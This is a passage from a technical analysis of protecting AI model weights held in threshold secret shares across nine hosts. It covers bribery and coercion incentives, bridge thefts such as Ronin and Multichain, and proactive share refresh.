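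Even a correctly priced fine may be paid by someone other than the host. With a 50% chance of detection, a $1 billion fine costs host 6 an average of $500 million. If the state orders the theft and refunds the fine, host 6 loses nothing, and the state has in effect bought a share for an average of $500 million. The developer can ensure it collects the fine by holding a deposit, but this doesn't make the share too expensive for the state.

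### Shares, money and cover

The theft depends on the shares of hosts 6 to 8. Without them, the five clouds would be one share short of the threshold *k* = 6, because host 9 would refuse to help.

The state can also pay. Colluding was worth −$200 million to a cloud that valued the model at $300 million and had a 50% chance of losing $1 billion. If the state adds $250 million, the same calculation gives, in millions of dollars,

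300 + 250 − 0.5 × 1,000 = +50,

and a rational cloud accepts. To deter a cloud that is offered a payment *P*, the penalty must exceed

2(300 + *P*).

That is $1.1 billion for a payment of $250 million and $10.6 billion for a payment of $5 billion. The state can read the fine in the contract, or guess it, before deciding how much to offer, so no fixed fine is enough if the state's budget is unlimited. The developer also cannot keep raising the fine. If a $20 billion loss would bankrupt the cloud, no fine can deter it from accepting $10 billion.

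These figures assume the cloud also keeps a copy of the model. A state that wanted to be the only thief would have to pay each cloud more than $500 million instead of more than $200 million.

Payments can leave traces that help the developer detect collusion. If the $250 million payment raised the chance of detection from 50% to 60%, the cloud would expect to lose $50 million by colluding and would refuse. The developer should therefore watch for large new contracts between its hosts and companies linked to the state.

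But the state can also lower the chance of detection by rebuilding the model in a building that foreign investigators may not enter and forbidding everyone involved from speaking about it. If the chance of detection falls to 25%, colluding is worth $300 million − $250 million = $50 million, the same as if the state had paid the cloud.

A threat can have the same effect as a payment. Suppose the state threatens to shut the cloud out of its market, which would cost the cloud $250 million. Colluding would cost it $200 million, so the cloud colludes, and the state pays nothing.

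### Promises the state never has to keep

A briber can sometimes change everyone's behaviour without paying anything. The Ethereum Foundation's *p epsilon attack* (2015) describes a vote in which each voter earns a reward *P* for voting with the majority. An attacker who wants option 1 to win promises to pay everyone who votes for it *P* plus a little extra, but only if option 1 loses. Each voter then earns more by voting for option 1, whatever the others do. Unless altruists dominate the vote, option 1 wins and the attacker owes nothing.

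A state's promise to compensate clouds if the theft fails works on a cloud whose only worry is that too few others will join, but not on one that would lose by colluding even if the theft succeeded. Suppose the chance of detection is only 5%, so a successful theft is worth 300 − 50 = $250 million to each cloud. If fewer than three clouds join, those that handed over their shares get nothing and still face an average loss of $50 million. The state can promise each of them $60 million if the attempt fails. Joining is then better than refusing in either case, so enough clouds join, the theft succeeds and the state never pays.

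The state could also undermine the race to report by offering each cloud a bonus on condition that nobody reports. In the earlier example with two clouds, each ended up with $320 million if neither reported, and a cloud that reported alone got $340 million. If the bonus is more than $20 million, a cloud that expects its partner to stay silent does better by staying silent too. With a bonus of $250 million, silence is the better choice if the cloud thinks its partner is at least 70% likely to stay silent. With $1 billion, a likelihood of 35% is enough. The developer can raise the reward for reporting, but it then has to raise the fine as well, and the state can outbid it again.

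Colluders would still have to trust the state to pay. Soóki-Tóth and Seres (2025) study bribes to validators, the participants who approve entries on a blockchain. They note that anyone can often check efficiently, for example from a signature, that a validator has broken the rules, so a program can pay the bribe automatically once the validator does so. A signed share would be just as easy to check and pay for, so the developer has another reason to keep the means of checking shares to itself.

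*Trustless Consensus Manipulation Through Bribing Contracts* warns against measuring security by the total wealth at stake. Ethereum's validators had deposited about $115 billion, but a briber might need to pay them only slightly more than the rewards they would earn by following the rules. Similarly, a cloud company may be worth a trillion dollars, but only the loss it expects from selling one share of the model weights deters it from doing so.

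Adding hosts does not always make bribery more expensive, either. In the model in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (2023), a miner deciding whether to sell computing power to an attacker weighs the future income it would lose by how much its own sale raises the attack's chance of success. Suppose a theft would end hosting contracts worth $400 million to each cloud. If a cloud is 90% sure that the state will find three others anyway, refusing protects only $40 million of that income on average. Losses that fall on every host are therefore a weak deterrent, and the developer should rely on penalties that fall only on the guilty hosts.

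### The price of malice

*When Selfish Meets Evil* (Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer, 2006) introduced a way to measure how much malicious players harm a group of selfish ones. In its example, each owner of a computer in a grid network either installs anti-virus software at a cost of 1 or risks an infection that costs *L*. A virus then starts at a random computer and spreads to every unprotected computer connected to it. With *n* computers in the grid, an unprotected computer in a connected group of *m* unprotected computers has an expected loss of *Lm*/*n*, so its owner installs the software if *m* would exceed *n*/*L*. Malicious owners falsely claim to have installed the software, which connects groups that the other owners thought were separate.

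The price of malice compares the worst equilibrium with malicious players to the worst one without them, in each case as a multiple of the lowest cost that full cooperation could achieve. Only the selfish players' costs count. If the selfish players don't know that anyone is malicious, the price grows roughly as

1 + *b*²/*L* + *b*³/(*sL*),

where *b* is the number of malicious players and *s* the number of selfish ones, as Dabrowski (2006) sets out in *A Review of The Price of Malice and the Price of Anarchy*. This holds up to a constant factor while *b* is below about half of *L*. With 10,000 computers and an *L* of 100, ten malicious players give a value of about 2 and twenty give about 5. Doubling their number quadruples the added harm, because they do damage by connecting groups to each other as well as by leaving themselves unprotected.

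The result can reverse if the selfish players know how many malicious ones there are and prepare for the worst. More selfish players then install the software, and the group may end up better off than if nobody were malicious. Schmid calls this gain the "fear factor" and suggests that designers might use it deliberately. In the virus game, the gain is at most a factor of about 27.

Babaioff and colleagues criticise this analysis because each selfish player acts as if every malicious player were attacking it, and because the two equilibria being compared may come from different versions of the game. They instead compare the same game with and without a malicious player. In their model, travellers on road-like networks choose routes to minimise their own delay, and the malicious player tries to maximise everyone else's. They too find that the malicious player sometimes leaves the others better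 off. Adding a malicious player can also eliminate the stable set of fixed choices that such games normally have, unless that player chooses at random.

Malicious hosts, like malicious players, do much of their damage through other people's decisions. But the measure itself doesn't suit hosts, because it leaves out the developer. When the state pays three clouds $250 million each, each cloud is on average $50 million better off than if it had refused. By this measure the malicious hosts have improved the outcome, even though the developer has lost its model.

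The fear factor is more useful. Babaioff and colleagues illustrate it with a variant of the prisoner's dilemma in which a player can "inspect", which hurts both the inspector and anyone who cheats. If one player is malicious enough to inspect, the others cooperate. A developer could create a similar fear by having a trusted party offer the clouds fake deals and fining any cloud that accepts. Suppose a genuine offer is worth $50 million to a cloud and accepting a fake one costs it $1 billion. The cloud should refuse if more than about one offer in 21 is fake. But if the state raises its payment from $250 million to $1 billion, a genuine offer is worth $800 million, and the cloud should accept unless at least 44% of offers are fake. The state could also pay in advance, which would be expensive for the developer to imitate.

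### The lotus-eater attack

An attacker can also disable a service by giving nodes what they need. *The Lotus-Eater Attack* (Kash, Friedman and Halpern, 2008) simulates this on BAR Gossip, a protocol for distributing live video that builds on the BAR model. A broadcaster sends each piece of the video to a few nodes, which then trade pieces one for one. A node that already has every piece has no reason to trade, so the attacker supplies most nodes with every piece, leaving the rest with hardly anyone to trade with.

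The simulation had 250 nodes, and viewers needed more than 93% of the pieces. If the attacker's nodes stopped working, the attacker had to control 42% of the network to spoil the video for the other nodes. If it supplied 70% of the network and ignored the rest, it needed only 22%. If it could also send pieces outside the normal exchanges, it needed only 4%.

Hosts don't trade shares, so these percentages don't measure how many hosts an attacker needs. But a hosting service has the same weakness if its hosts help only while they want something in return. Kash and colleagues compare the attack to companies signing exclusive contracts or keeping lawyers on retainer so that nobody else can use them. At *k* = 6, with hosts 6 to 8 withholding their shares, a state could stop the service by offering one cloud slightly more than its $20 million fee to drop the developer as a customer, and the cloud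 might not have to break its contract.

Satisfying a host doesn't by itself make it reveal its share, but it reduces the penalty from lost business. Suppose $500 million of the cloud's $1 billion loss would come from customers withdrawing business, and the state promises to replace that business. Colluding is then worth 300 − 0.5 × 500 = $50 million, the same as with a $250 million bribe, and the new business looks like ordinary trade.

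Kash and colleagues find that obedient nodes make a network harder to attack. When nodes agreed to give one more piece than they received and were slightly more generous in another kind of exchange, the attacker had to control almost 50% more of the network. A developer can't make a cloud provider altruistic, but it can require long notice and the return of the share before a contract ends. A host like the institute, which would keep serving no matter what it was offered, adds more protection than its single share would indicate.

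### Guarantees stated as a cost

Some designs claim only that an attack costs too much, not that it is impossible. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* separates two questions about a blockchain: how large a fraction of some costly resource an attacker can control before security fails, and how likely it is that anyone will acquire that much and attack. The second question is meaningful only with an economic model of the attack. The paper's list of possible attackers includes an unfriendly state.

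*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) sets such a goal for AI models that many participants train and run together. In a "Protocol Model", no group can extract a usable copy without using more computing power than training the model from scratch would take. Long did not specify how to build one. Long and colleagues tried to do so in their 2026 design, which gives participants blocks of layers and keeps transforming them.

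In a simplified version of the method, one block multiplies its input by 6 and the next by 5, so together they multiply by 30. The participants pick a random number, say 2, then multiply the first block's weight by it and divide the second's by it. The weights become 12 and 2.5, and their product is still 30. Next time they pick 3, and the weights become 36 and 0.83. A thief who combines the old 12 with the new 0.83 gets 10 instead of 30. The real method uses large random matrices in place of numbers like 2 and 3, and the participants discard each one after use.

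Long and colleagues tested what a thief could do with a complete set of mismatched blocks from a language model with about a billion weights. The combined model initially predicted text no better than an untrained one. Repairing it with further training took at least 60% of the computing power needed to train an equally good model from scratch. This falls short of the 2024 goal, but Long and colleagues argue that even 10% would probably be out of reach for individual attackers and coalitions.

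For a model that cost $1 billion to train, 60% is $600 million. That would stop ideologues without much money, such as the engineers at host 8, who could publish mismatched blocks but not a working model. It would not stop a rich state with enough chips, and a state that planned to train a comparable model anyway would save $400 million. The cost might also be lower for nine hosts than in the experiment, because nine blocks have only eight boundaries to repair, while the experiment made the blocks mismatched at every layer.

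The design also assumes that an attacker controls a small fraction of many nodes and collects blocks over time, so it can't stop hosts that pool a full set of blocks from the same moment. Even an incomplete set is useful. Long and colleagues acknowledge that a thief with most of the blocks can keep them fixed and train replacements for the rest. With secret sharing at *k* = 6, by contrast, five shares save the thief no training. A developer could use such transformations as an extra obstacle, but not as a substitute for a threshold.

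### States as rational attackers

One objection is that states also weigh costs and benefits. They respond to sanctions and fear retaliation, so perhaps the developer should treat the state behind hosts 6 and 7 as a rational attacker with different aims.

*Byzantine Agreement with a Rational Adversary* (Groce, Katz and colleagues, 2012) shows how much this can achieve. In its model, the parties must agree on a bit, 0 or 1. One rational adversary controls some of them, and the rest are honest. Suppose the adversary likes disagreement best, then 1, then 0. If the parties have a reliable broadcast channel, each can announce its bit, and everyone adopts 1 if all the announcements are 1 and 0 otherwise. The adversary gains nothing by spoiling a unanimous vote for 1, because the result would be 0, which it likes least.

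How many dishonest parties the others can tolerate depends on what the designer knows. With nine parties, the limits for reaching agreement are:

| What the designer knows about the adversary | Dishonest parties tolerated |
|---|---|
| Its complete preferences | 8 |
| Only that it likes disagreement least | 4 |
| Only that it likes disagreement best | 2 |

If the designer knows nothing about the adversary's preferences, the problem is the same as with an ordinary malicious adversary. Treating a state as rational therefore helps only as far as the developer knows what the state wants, and it does not help if the state wants the worst outcome.

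The punishment in this protocol works because the honest parties decide the final bit. A developer can't take back a stolen model, so it would need another punishment that the state dislikes more than it values having the weights. Groce and colleagues also warn that an adversary may break one part of a larger protocol, apparently against its own interests, because doing so helps it elsewhere. A state may forfeit a deposit over a model for the same reason.

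*Rational Protocol Design* (Garay, Katz and colleagues, 2013) describes a game that is closer to the developer's problem. The designer publishes a protocol, then an outside attacker studies it and decides which parties to corrupt. Each corruption has a cost, and the attacker gains if it breaks privacy or correctness. In one result, the parties can compute any function securely if breaking privacy is worth less to the attacker than the cost of corrupting half of them (five, if there are nine). In this model the attacker must choose all its targets at the start, whereas a state could approach the clouds one by one.

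The same idea gives a price for stored shares. The state already has the shares of hosts 6 to 8 and needs three clouds, each of which wants more than $200 million. If the model is worth less than $600 million to the state, it won't buy them. For a fine *F* and a model worth *G* to the state, both in millions of dollars, the arrangement is safe if

3(0.5*F* − 300) > *G*.

A model worth $30 billion to the state would require a fine above $20.6 billion for each cloud.

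Most of the results by Garay and colleagues need only bounds on the attacker's gains, so the developer would need an upper limit on what the model is worth to the state and a lower limit on what each cloud would charge. A market price might help with the second, but nobody can look up what a military or political advantage is worth to a foreign government. Garay and colleagues also assume that the attacker's gain is the designer's loss, but a state might gain little from a model whose theft did the developer and the public enormous harm.

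If the state has a 20% chance of being identified and the model is worth $30 billion to it, sanctions would have to cost it more than $150 billion to deter it. The developer cannot impose them. Its own government would have to decide, after the theft, whether to accept the damage to its trade and the risk of retaliation, and the foreign state may doubt that it would. Good relations between governments may well make theft less likely, but they could break down during the contract, so they don't justify taking hosts 6 and 7 off the Byzantine list.

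### Ideologues who fear prison

A prison sentence, unlike a fine on host 8, punishes the person who copies the share. The threat of prison probably deters most people who favour open weights, including some who would accept losing their jobs. The developer should therefore make sure that its contracts and the host's local law make clear that copying a share is a crime.

But the developer needs to deter the most determined person with access, not the average one. Suppose 20 people at a host could each copy the share alone, and the threat of prison has a 98% chance of deterring any given one. If their choices are independent, the chance that it fails to deter at least one of them is

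1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%.

If only two people have access, the chance is 4%. Limiting access may therefore help more than a longer prison sentence. Some people may also expect to leak anonymously, or be willing to go to prison for an act they consider a duty. The two engineers at host 8 already accepted one serious penalty for publishing a model, and the developer cannot test whether a harsher one would stop them.

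### Counting every host as Byzantine

If incentives can fail even for commercial clouds, the developer might count every host as Byzantine. But secret sharing cannot protect the weights from nine Byzantine hosts, because together they have all nine shares. The nearest workable choice is to require all nine shares to reconstruct the weights (*k* = 9), which lets any single host stop the service. Even if no host did so deliberately and each had only a 2% chance of losing its share in a year, the chance of losing at least one share would be about 17%.

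Less drastic changes can also make bribery more expensive. The table assumes that each cloud provider would only accept a bribe of more than $200 million and that host 9 can't be bribed.

| Arrangement | Clouds the state must buy | Total payment | Absent hosts that stop the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine hosts, *k* = 6 | 3 | Over $600 million | 4 |
| The same, with host 7 replaced by an independent cloud | 4 | Over $800 million | 4 |
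| Hosts 6–8 dropped, *k* = 5 | 5 | Over $1 billion | 2 |
| Nine hosts, *k* = 9 | Theft is impossible without host 9 | – | 1 |

Replacing host 7 raises the price by a third and does not reduce availability. Dropping hosts 6 to 8 raises the price further and forces the state to win over every cloud, any of which might report the approach. It also increases the risk of a stoppage, but a developer with its own copy of the weights can tolerate that. The payments in the table are still small for a large state, so the number of separate companies that would have to agree is a better measure of safety than the total price.

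## Reviewing the arrangement when a host changes

A developer classifies its hosts based on the facts at one moment, but a new law, an acquisition, an arrest, a break-in or a change of staff can turn a rational host into a Byzantine one. In the running example, one such change lets two clouds steal the weights, where three were needed before. It also lets the Byzantine hosts stop the service.

### Events that call for a review

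With three Byzantine hosts and coalitions of up to two clouds, secrecy requires *k* to be at least 6 and availability requires it to be at most 6. Only 6 meets both requirements, which leaves no margin if the developer has underestimated the number of Byzantine hosts or the size of a coalition. Each additional Byzantine host raises the minimum by one and lowers the maximum by one, while a larger coalition raises only the minimum.

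| Event | *t* | *c* | Lowest safe *k* | Highest workable *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| A new law lets a government command host 5 without a court | 4 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Police detain host 3's only administrator and take his passwords | 4 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| An intruder breaks into host 4 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Host 1 buys host 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| Host 9's new board puts income before its promises | 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
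| An independent company buys host 7 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 7 |

When host 1 buys host 2, a coalition of two companies can hold three shares. The change at host 9 doesn't change any of the numbers, but the fines now have to deter the institute as well as the cloud providers.

Even after the sale of host 7, the developer should keep counting it as Byzantine until the hosts have new shares and the old ones are useless. The state may have copied host 7's share before the sale.

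Control of an organisation can cost far less than the value of the assets it manages. White's *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* describes an attacker who gained control of two applications holding $9.5 million by buying $20,200 of voting tokens. A developer should ask who could outvote a host's present owners, and require notice before any sale.

Some of these events are secret, so the developer also needs reviews at fixed intervals. Two thefts from cryptocurrency services show what to check in these reviews.

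### The Ronin theft

The Ronin bridge moved cryptocurrency between Ethereum and the blockchain of an online game, Axie Infinity. A withdrawal needed signatures from five of the bridge's nine computers, called validators. According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), an attacker used five validators' keys on 23 March 2022 to take 173,600 ether and 25.5 million units of USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. UPI (2022) reported that the FBI put the loss at $620 million and blamed hackers connected to the North Korean government.

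Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the nine validators. Ronin's *Back to Building* explains that the attacker deceived one Sky Mavis employee and used that person's access to reach the company's validators. The fifth signature came from a validator run by a separate organisation, Axie DAO. In November 2021 Axie DAO had allowed Sky Mavis to sign transactions on its behalf, to help with a surge in users. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission.

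A developer counting the hosts each administrator could reach would have found four for Sky Mavis in the ownership records, but would have found the fifth only by checking which permissions still worked. Asking Axie DAO might not have helped, since its staff may have believed the permission had ended with the arrangement. A review should therefore test old permissions as well as ask about them.

A security expert quoted by SC Media said that too few independent organisations ran Ronin's validators, so the attacker had to break into only one. This is a better diagnosis than Ronin's first one, which named the small number of validators as the root cause. Ronin planned to have 21 validators within three months and eventually more than 100. If Sky Mavis had run 40 validators out of 90, with the same permission from a few others, the larger number would have added little security.

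Ronin had chosen five signatures because some validators kept falling behind. After the theft it raised the number to eight, so two absent validators could stop withdrawals. It could make the change quickly because each validator had its own complete key and the threshold was only a rule for counting signatures. A developer can't change *k* this way for secret-shared weights, because *k* is fixed by the degree of the polynomial used to make the shares. Any six shares issued at *k* = 6 will always rebuild the weights.

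### The collapse of Multichain

Multichain ran a similar bridge and used secure multi-party computation to split its keys among several nodes. In *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (2024), heard in the High Court of Singapore, the claimant said that Multichain's user agreement promised nodes "incapable of one-person control".

On 21 May 2023, Chinese police took Multichain's chief executive, Zhaojun, from his home. In a statement republished by Binance, the company said that its node operators then found that their access keys no longer worked. All the node servers ran under Zhaojun's personal cloud account, which no one else on the team could log in to. Within days, users found their funds stuck.

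On 7 July someone moved more than $127 million out of the bridge. Zhaojun's sister said the cloud account showed a login from Kunming, China. On 9 July she moved the remaining assets, which The Block put at $220 million, to her own accounts. The police detained her too on 13 July, and Multichain then shut down.

Whoever controlled the cloud account could revoke each node operator's key to its own server and use the servers, so the operators were less independent than they looked. A developer should ask who can remove a host's administrators, as well as who can log in. In the running example, if one person's account held the servers of all nine hosts, *t* would be 9 and no *k* would protect the weights.

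Warnings may also come late. Multichain announced on 30 May that it could not reach its chief executive, but it did not tell users he had been detained until more than seven weeks after the detention, partly on its lawyer's advice. If a host suddenly can't produce the person responsible for its share, the developer should begin a review without waiting for an explanation.

The case does not show that the police took the money. Nobody has publicly established who logged in from Kunming, and the Singapore court relied mainly on the claimant's version of events because the Multichain companies did not take part. The person's identity hardly affects the choice of *t*, because a single account gave anyone using it access to every node.

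### Stolen coins and copied weights

Both thefts were easier to notice than a theft of weights would be. Stolen coins are missing from their owner's account, and anyone can see their movements on a public blockchain. Even so, Ronin's staff took six days to notice the theft, and found out only because a user could not withdraw 5,000 ether. A theft of weights would give customers no such problem to report.

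The victims could also get some of the coins back, but seizing or freezing assets would not take a copied model away from a thief. The FBI recovered over $30 million of the Ronin money (Schneier on Security, *FBI Seizes Stolen Cryptocurrencies*, 2022). Norway's economic crime authority, Økokrim, seized about 60 million kroner more and passed it to Ronin, which had already reimbursed players. In October 2025 a New York court kept a freeze on $63 million of the stolen Multichain money (The Block, *New York judge grants relief to Multichain liquidators*, 2025).

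However, a thief can spend stolen coins at once, while a stolen model is useful to a thief only if they have enough chips to run it or can sell it to someone who does. The number of thefts from bridges may therefore overstate how often ordinary criminals would attack hosts. It is a weaker guide to how often states would attack, since they may have both the chips and the motive. Neither case tests whether fines prevent collusion, because there is no sign that separate companies agreed to steal anything.

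### How hosts refresh their shares

With ordinary secret sharing, an intruder can break into one host this year and another next year, keeping each share until it has enough to reconstruct the secret. *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (Ostrovsky and Yung, 1991) introduced a model of this attack. The intruder can control only a limited fraction of the machines at any one time, but may eventually have controlled all of them.

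Changing the secret would make any shares an attacker has collected worthless, but some secrets can't usefully be changed. *Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) gives medical records and Coca-Cola's formula as examples. Model weights are another, since an old version is still valuable after the developer trains a new one. The paper proposes changing the shares without changing the secret.

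In the earlier example with three hosts, the secret is 7, any two shares rebuild it and the shares are 10, 2 and 5, counting modulo 11. The hosts refresh them as follows:

1. Each host picks a random line whose constant term is 0. Suppose the slopes are 4, 9 and 1.
2. Each host privately sends every other host the value of its line at the recipient's position. Host 1, for example, sends 8 to host 2, and sends host 3 a 12, which leaves 1.
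3. Each host adds the three values for its position to its share, then erases the old share and the values.

The slopes add up to 14, which is 3 modulo 11, so the three shares rise by 3, 6 and 9 to become 2, 8 and 3. The new shares lie on a line with a slope of 6 and the same constant term, 7. But an intruder who combines host 1's old share, 10, with host 2's new share, 8, calculates the secret as 1 instead of 7.

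In general, if *f* is the old polynomial and *δ*ᵢ is the one that host *i* picks, the new polynomial is

*f*(*x*) + *δ*₁(*x*) + … + *δ*ₙ(*x*), with every *δ*ᵢ(0) = 0.

No host ever sees the secret, but a Byzantine host could destroy it by picking a polynomial with a nonzero constant term. Herzberg and colleagues therefore make each host publish a cryptographic commitment to its polynomial, so the others can check the values they receive. A host that finds a wrong value accuses the sender, which can defend itself by revealing that value. The hosts then leave out the polynomial of any host they caught cheating.

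When hosts refresh their shares, the limit on compromised hosts applies to each period between refreshes. An intruder must break into *k* hosts in one period, and a host that is compromised during a refresh counts in both the period before and the period after. If a secret has to last five years and the hosts refresh every week, the intruder has a week to collect the shares instead of five years.

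In the running example, hosts 6 to 8 are Byzantine in every period, so at *k* = 6 the intruder needs three more hosts. If, as before, each of the other six has an independent 2% chance of a break-in each year and no cloud colludes, the chance of theft over five years is about 1.4% without a refresh and about 0.08% with a refresh every year.

That improvement depends on removing intruders before each refresh, because an intruder that stays hidden in a host receives the new share. Herzberg and colleagues assume that a reboot removes intruders once someone notices them, and Ostrovsky and Yung assume that detection keeps pace with infection.

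Their guarantee against cheating hosts also requires fewer than half of the hosts to be compromised, so with nine hosts it covers *k* up to 5. At *k* = 6, the developer can run the refresh itself by picking a random polynomial with a constant term of 0 and sending each host the polynomial's value at that host's point. The developer must then erase the polynomial, because anyone who has it can turn old shares into new ones.

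Frequent changes give no protection if the whole key is exposed somewhere. In *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise*, White reports a theft from a service that required 100 of its 150 validators to sign and replaced its key every three days. Chainflip said it had found out how the key was exposed but did not publish the explanation. A developer's own copy of the weights or the key is the obvious place to look for such a weakness.

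### Hosts that keep their old shares

Refreshing the shares protects against an intruder that moves from host to host, but it does little against hosts that want to collude, because they can ignore the instruction to erase their old shares. Six hosts that keep their shares from the same period can pool them and rebuild the weights after any number of refreshes.

The developer can't check that a host has erased anything. Bartusek and Raizes (2024), in *Secret Sharing with Certified Deletion*, point out that anyone who obtains an ordinary digital share can copy and store it. They show how to make shares from quantum states instead, so that a host can prove it has destroyed its share. Hosts would have to preserve those states for as long as they held the shares, so this is not yet practical.

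For a host that keeps its old shares, the limit therefore applies to the whole life of the model. A cloud provider that is honest today but comes under state control in three years can hand over today's share then, even if it kept the share only through an automatic backup. The contract should require hosts to exclude shares from their general backups and to delete any separate backup at the next refresh.

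### New hosts and the cost of new shares

Hosts can also pass the secret to a different group with a different *k*. *PIVOT* (Sharma and Srivastava, 2026) uses this method in a service meant to run for many years. In the small example, hosts 1 and 2 now have the shares 2 and 8, and the secret is twice the first share minus the second, or 4 − 8 = −4, which equals 7 modulo 11. Host 1 therefore contributes 4, and host 2 contributes −8, which equals 3 modulo 11. Each splits its contribution among the new hosts, using the new threshold. Each new host adds up the pieces it receives to get its share of 7.

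Issuing new shares requires *k* of the old hosts to take part. If the Byzantine hosts refuse and fewer than *k* others remain, only a developer with its own copy of the weights can issue them.

When nine hosts refresh their shares of a model with 405 billion weights, each sends 810 gigabytes to each of the other eight, so the group sends 58 terabytes in total. At 10 gigabits a second, each host would need about an hour and a half to send its data.

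The cryptographic checks take more work. If the hosts pack the weights into 32-byte numbers, each host has to publish about 127 billion commitments at *k* = 6. At an assumed 10,000 commitments a second per processor core, that would take 1,000 cores three and a half hours, and the host would still have to check everyone else's values. This is reasonable for a yearly refresh but wasteful for a weekly one. If the developer runs the refresh itself, it sends only 7.3 terabytes, and hosts that trust the developer can skip the commitments.

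Hosts also can't erase their old shares until everyone has confirmed the new ones. In Sharma and Srivastava's scheme, the servers agree on the new set before switching to it and erase the old set only afterwards. With shares this large, each host would store both its old and new shares for hours, and an intruder who broke in during that time could take both.

Sharing only an encryption key avoids nearly all of this data transfer. The nine hosts would exchange about 2 kilobytes of new values, plus signatures, and only a newly appointed host would need to download the 810-gigabyte encrypted file. A developer that only stores its weights can therefore refresh the shares as often as it likes. Hosts that compute on shares of the weights themselves would still have to transfer the full amount of data.

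### If host 5 comes under state orders

Suppose the state behind hosts 6 and 7 buys control of host 5. This makes four Byzantine hosts, and at *k* = 6 they need shares from only two of the four remaining clouds. If each cloud would accept a little over $200 million, as in the earlier example, the price of a theft falls from about $600 million to about $400 million. The Byzantine hosts can also stop the service by withholding their shares, because the other five hosts (1 to 4 and 9) cannot supply the six shares needed.

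| Response | Clouds needed for a theft | Absent hosts that stop the service | Can the Byzantine hosts stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 2 of 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Lower *k* to 5 | 1 of 4 | 5 | No |
| Raise *k* to 7 | 3 of 4 | 3 | Yes |
| Replace host 5 with an independent cloud, *k* = 6 | 3 of 5 | 4 | No |
| Give hosts 5–7 no share, *k* = 5 | 4 of 4 | 2 | No |

Changing *k* alone can't fix both problems. Replacing host 5 restores the original arrangement. Leaving out all three hosts that the state commands makes theft even harder, but the service then stops if any two hosts are absent.

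These figures describe only the new shares. Hosts 5 to 8 still have four of the old ones. Two more would complete the set, and the remaining five hosts will have at least two between them unless four or more delete theirs. The old fines should therefore stay in force as long as the old model is worth stealing. If the developer relies on the race to report, a $500 million fine was enough when a theft needed three clouds but is too small now that it needs two.

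Withdrawing the model has the same weakness. The developer can end the contracts and ask for the shares back, but the state keeps what it has, and clouds that no longer earn fees have less to lose by selling theirs. Withdrawal makes sense if the developer can't find a trustworthy replacement or expects to lose another cloud soon. The developer should at least keep its next model off host 5.

The developer does best if it hears of the sale in advance. If the contract requires three months' notice, the hosts can move to new shares while host 5 is still rational and can help supply the six old shares needed for the transfer. If host 5 also deletes its old share before the sale, the state gains nothing from buying the host, and a theft using the old shares would still require three clouds.
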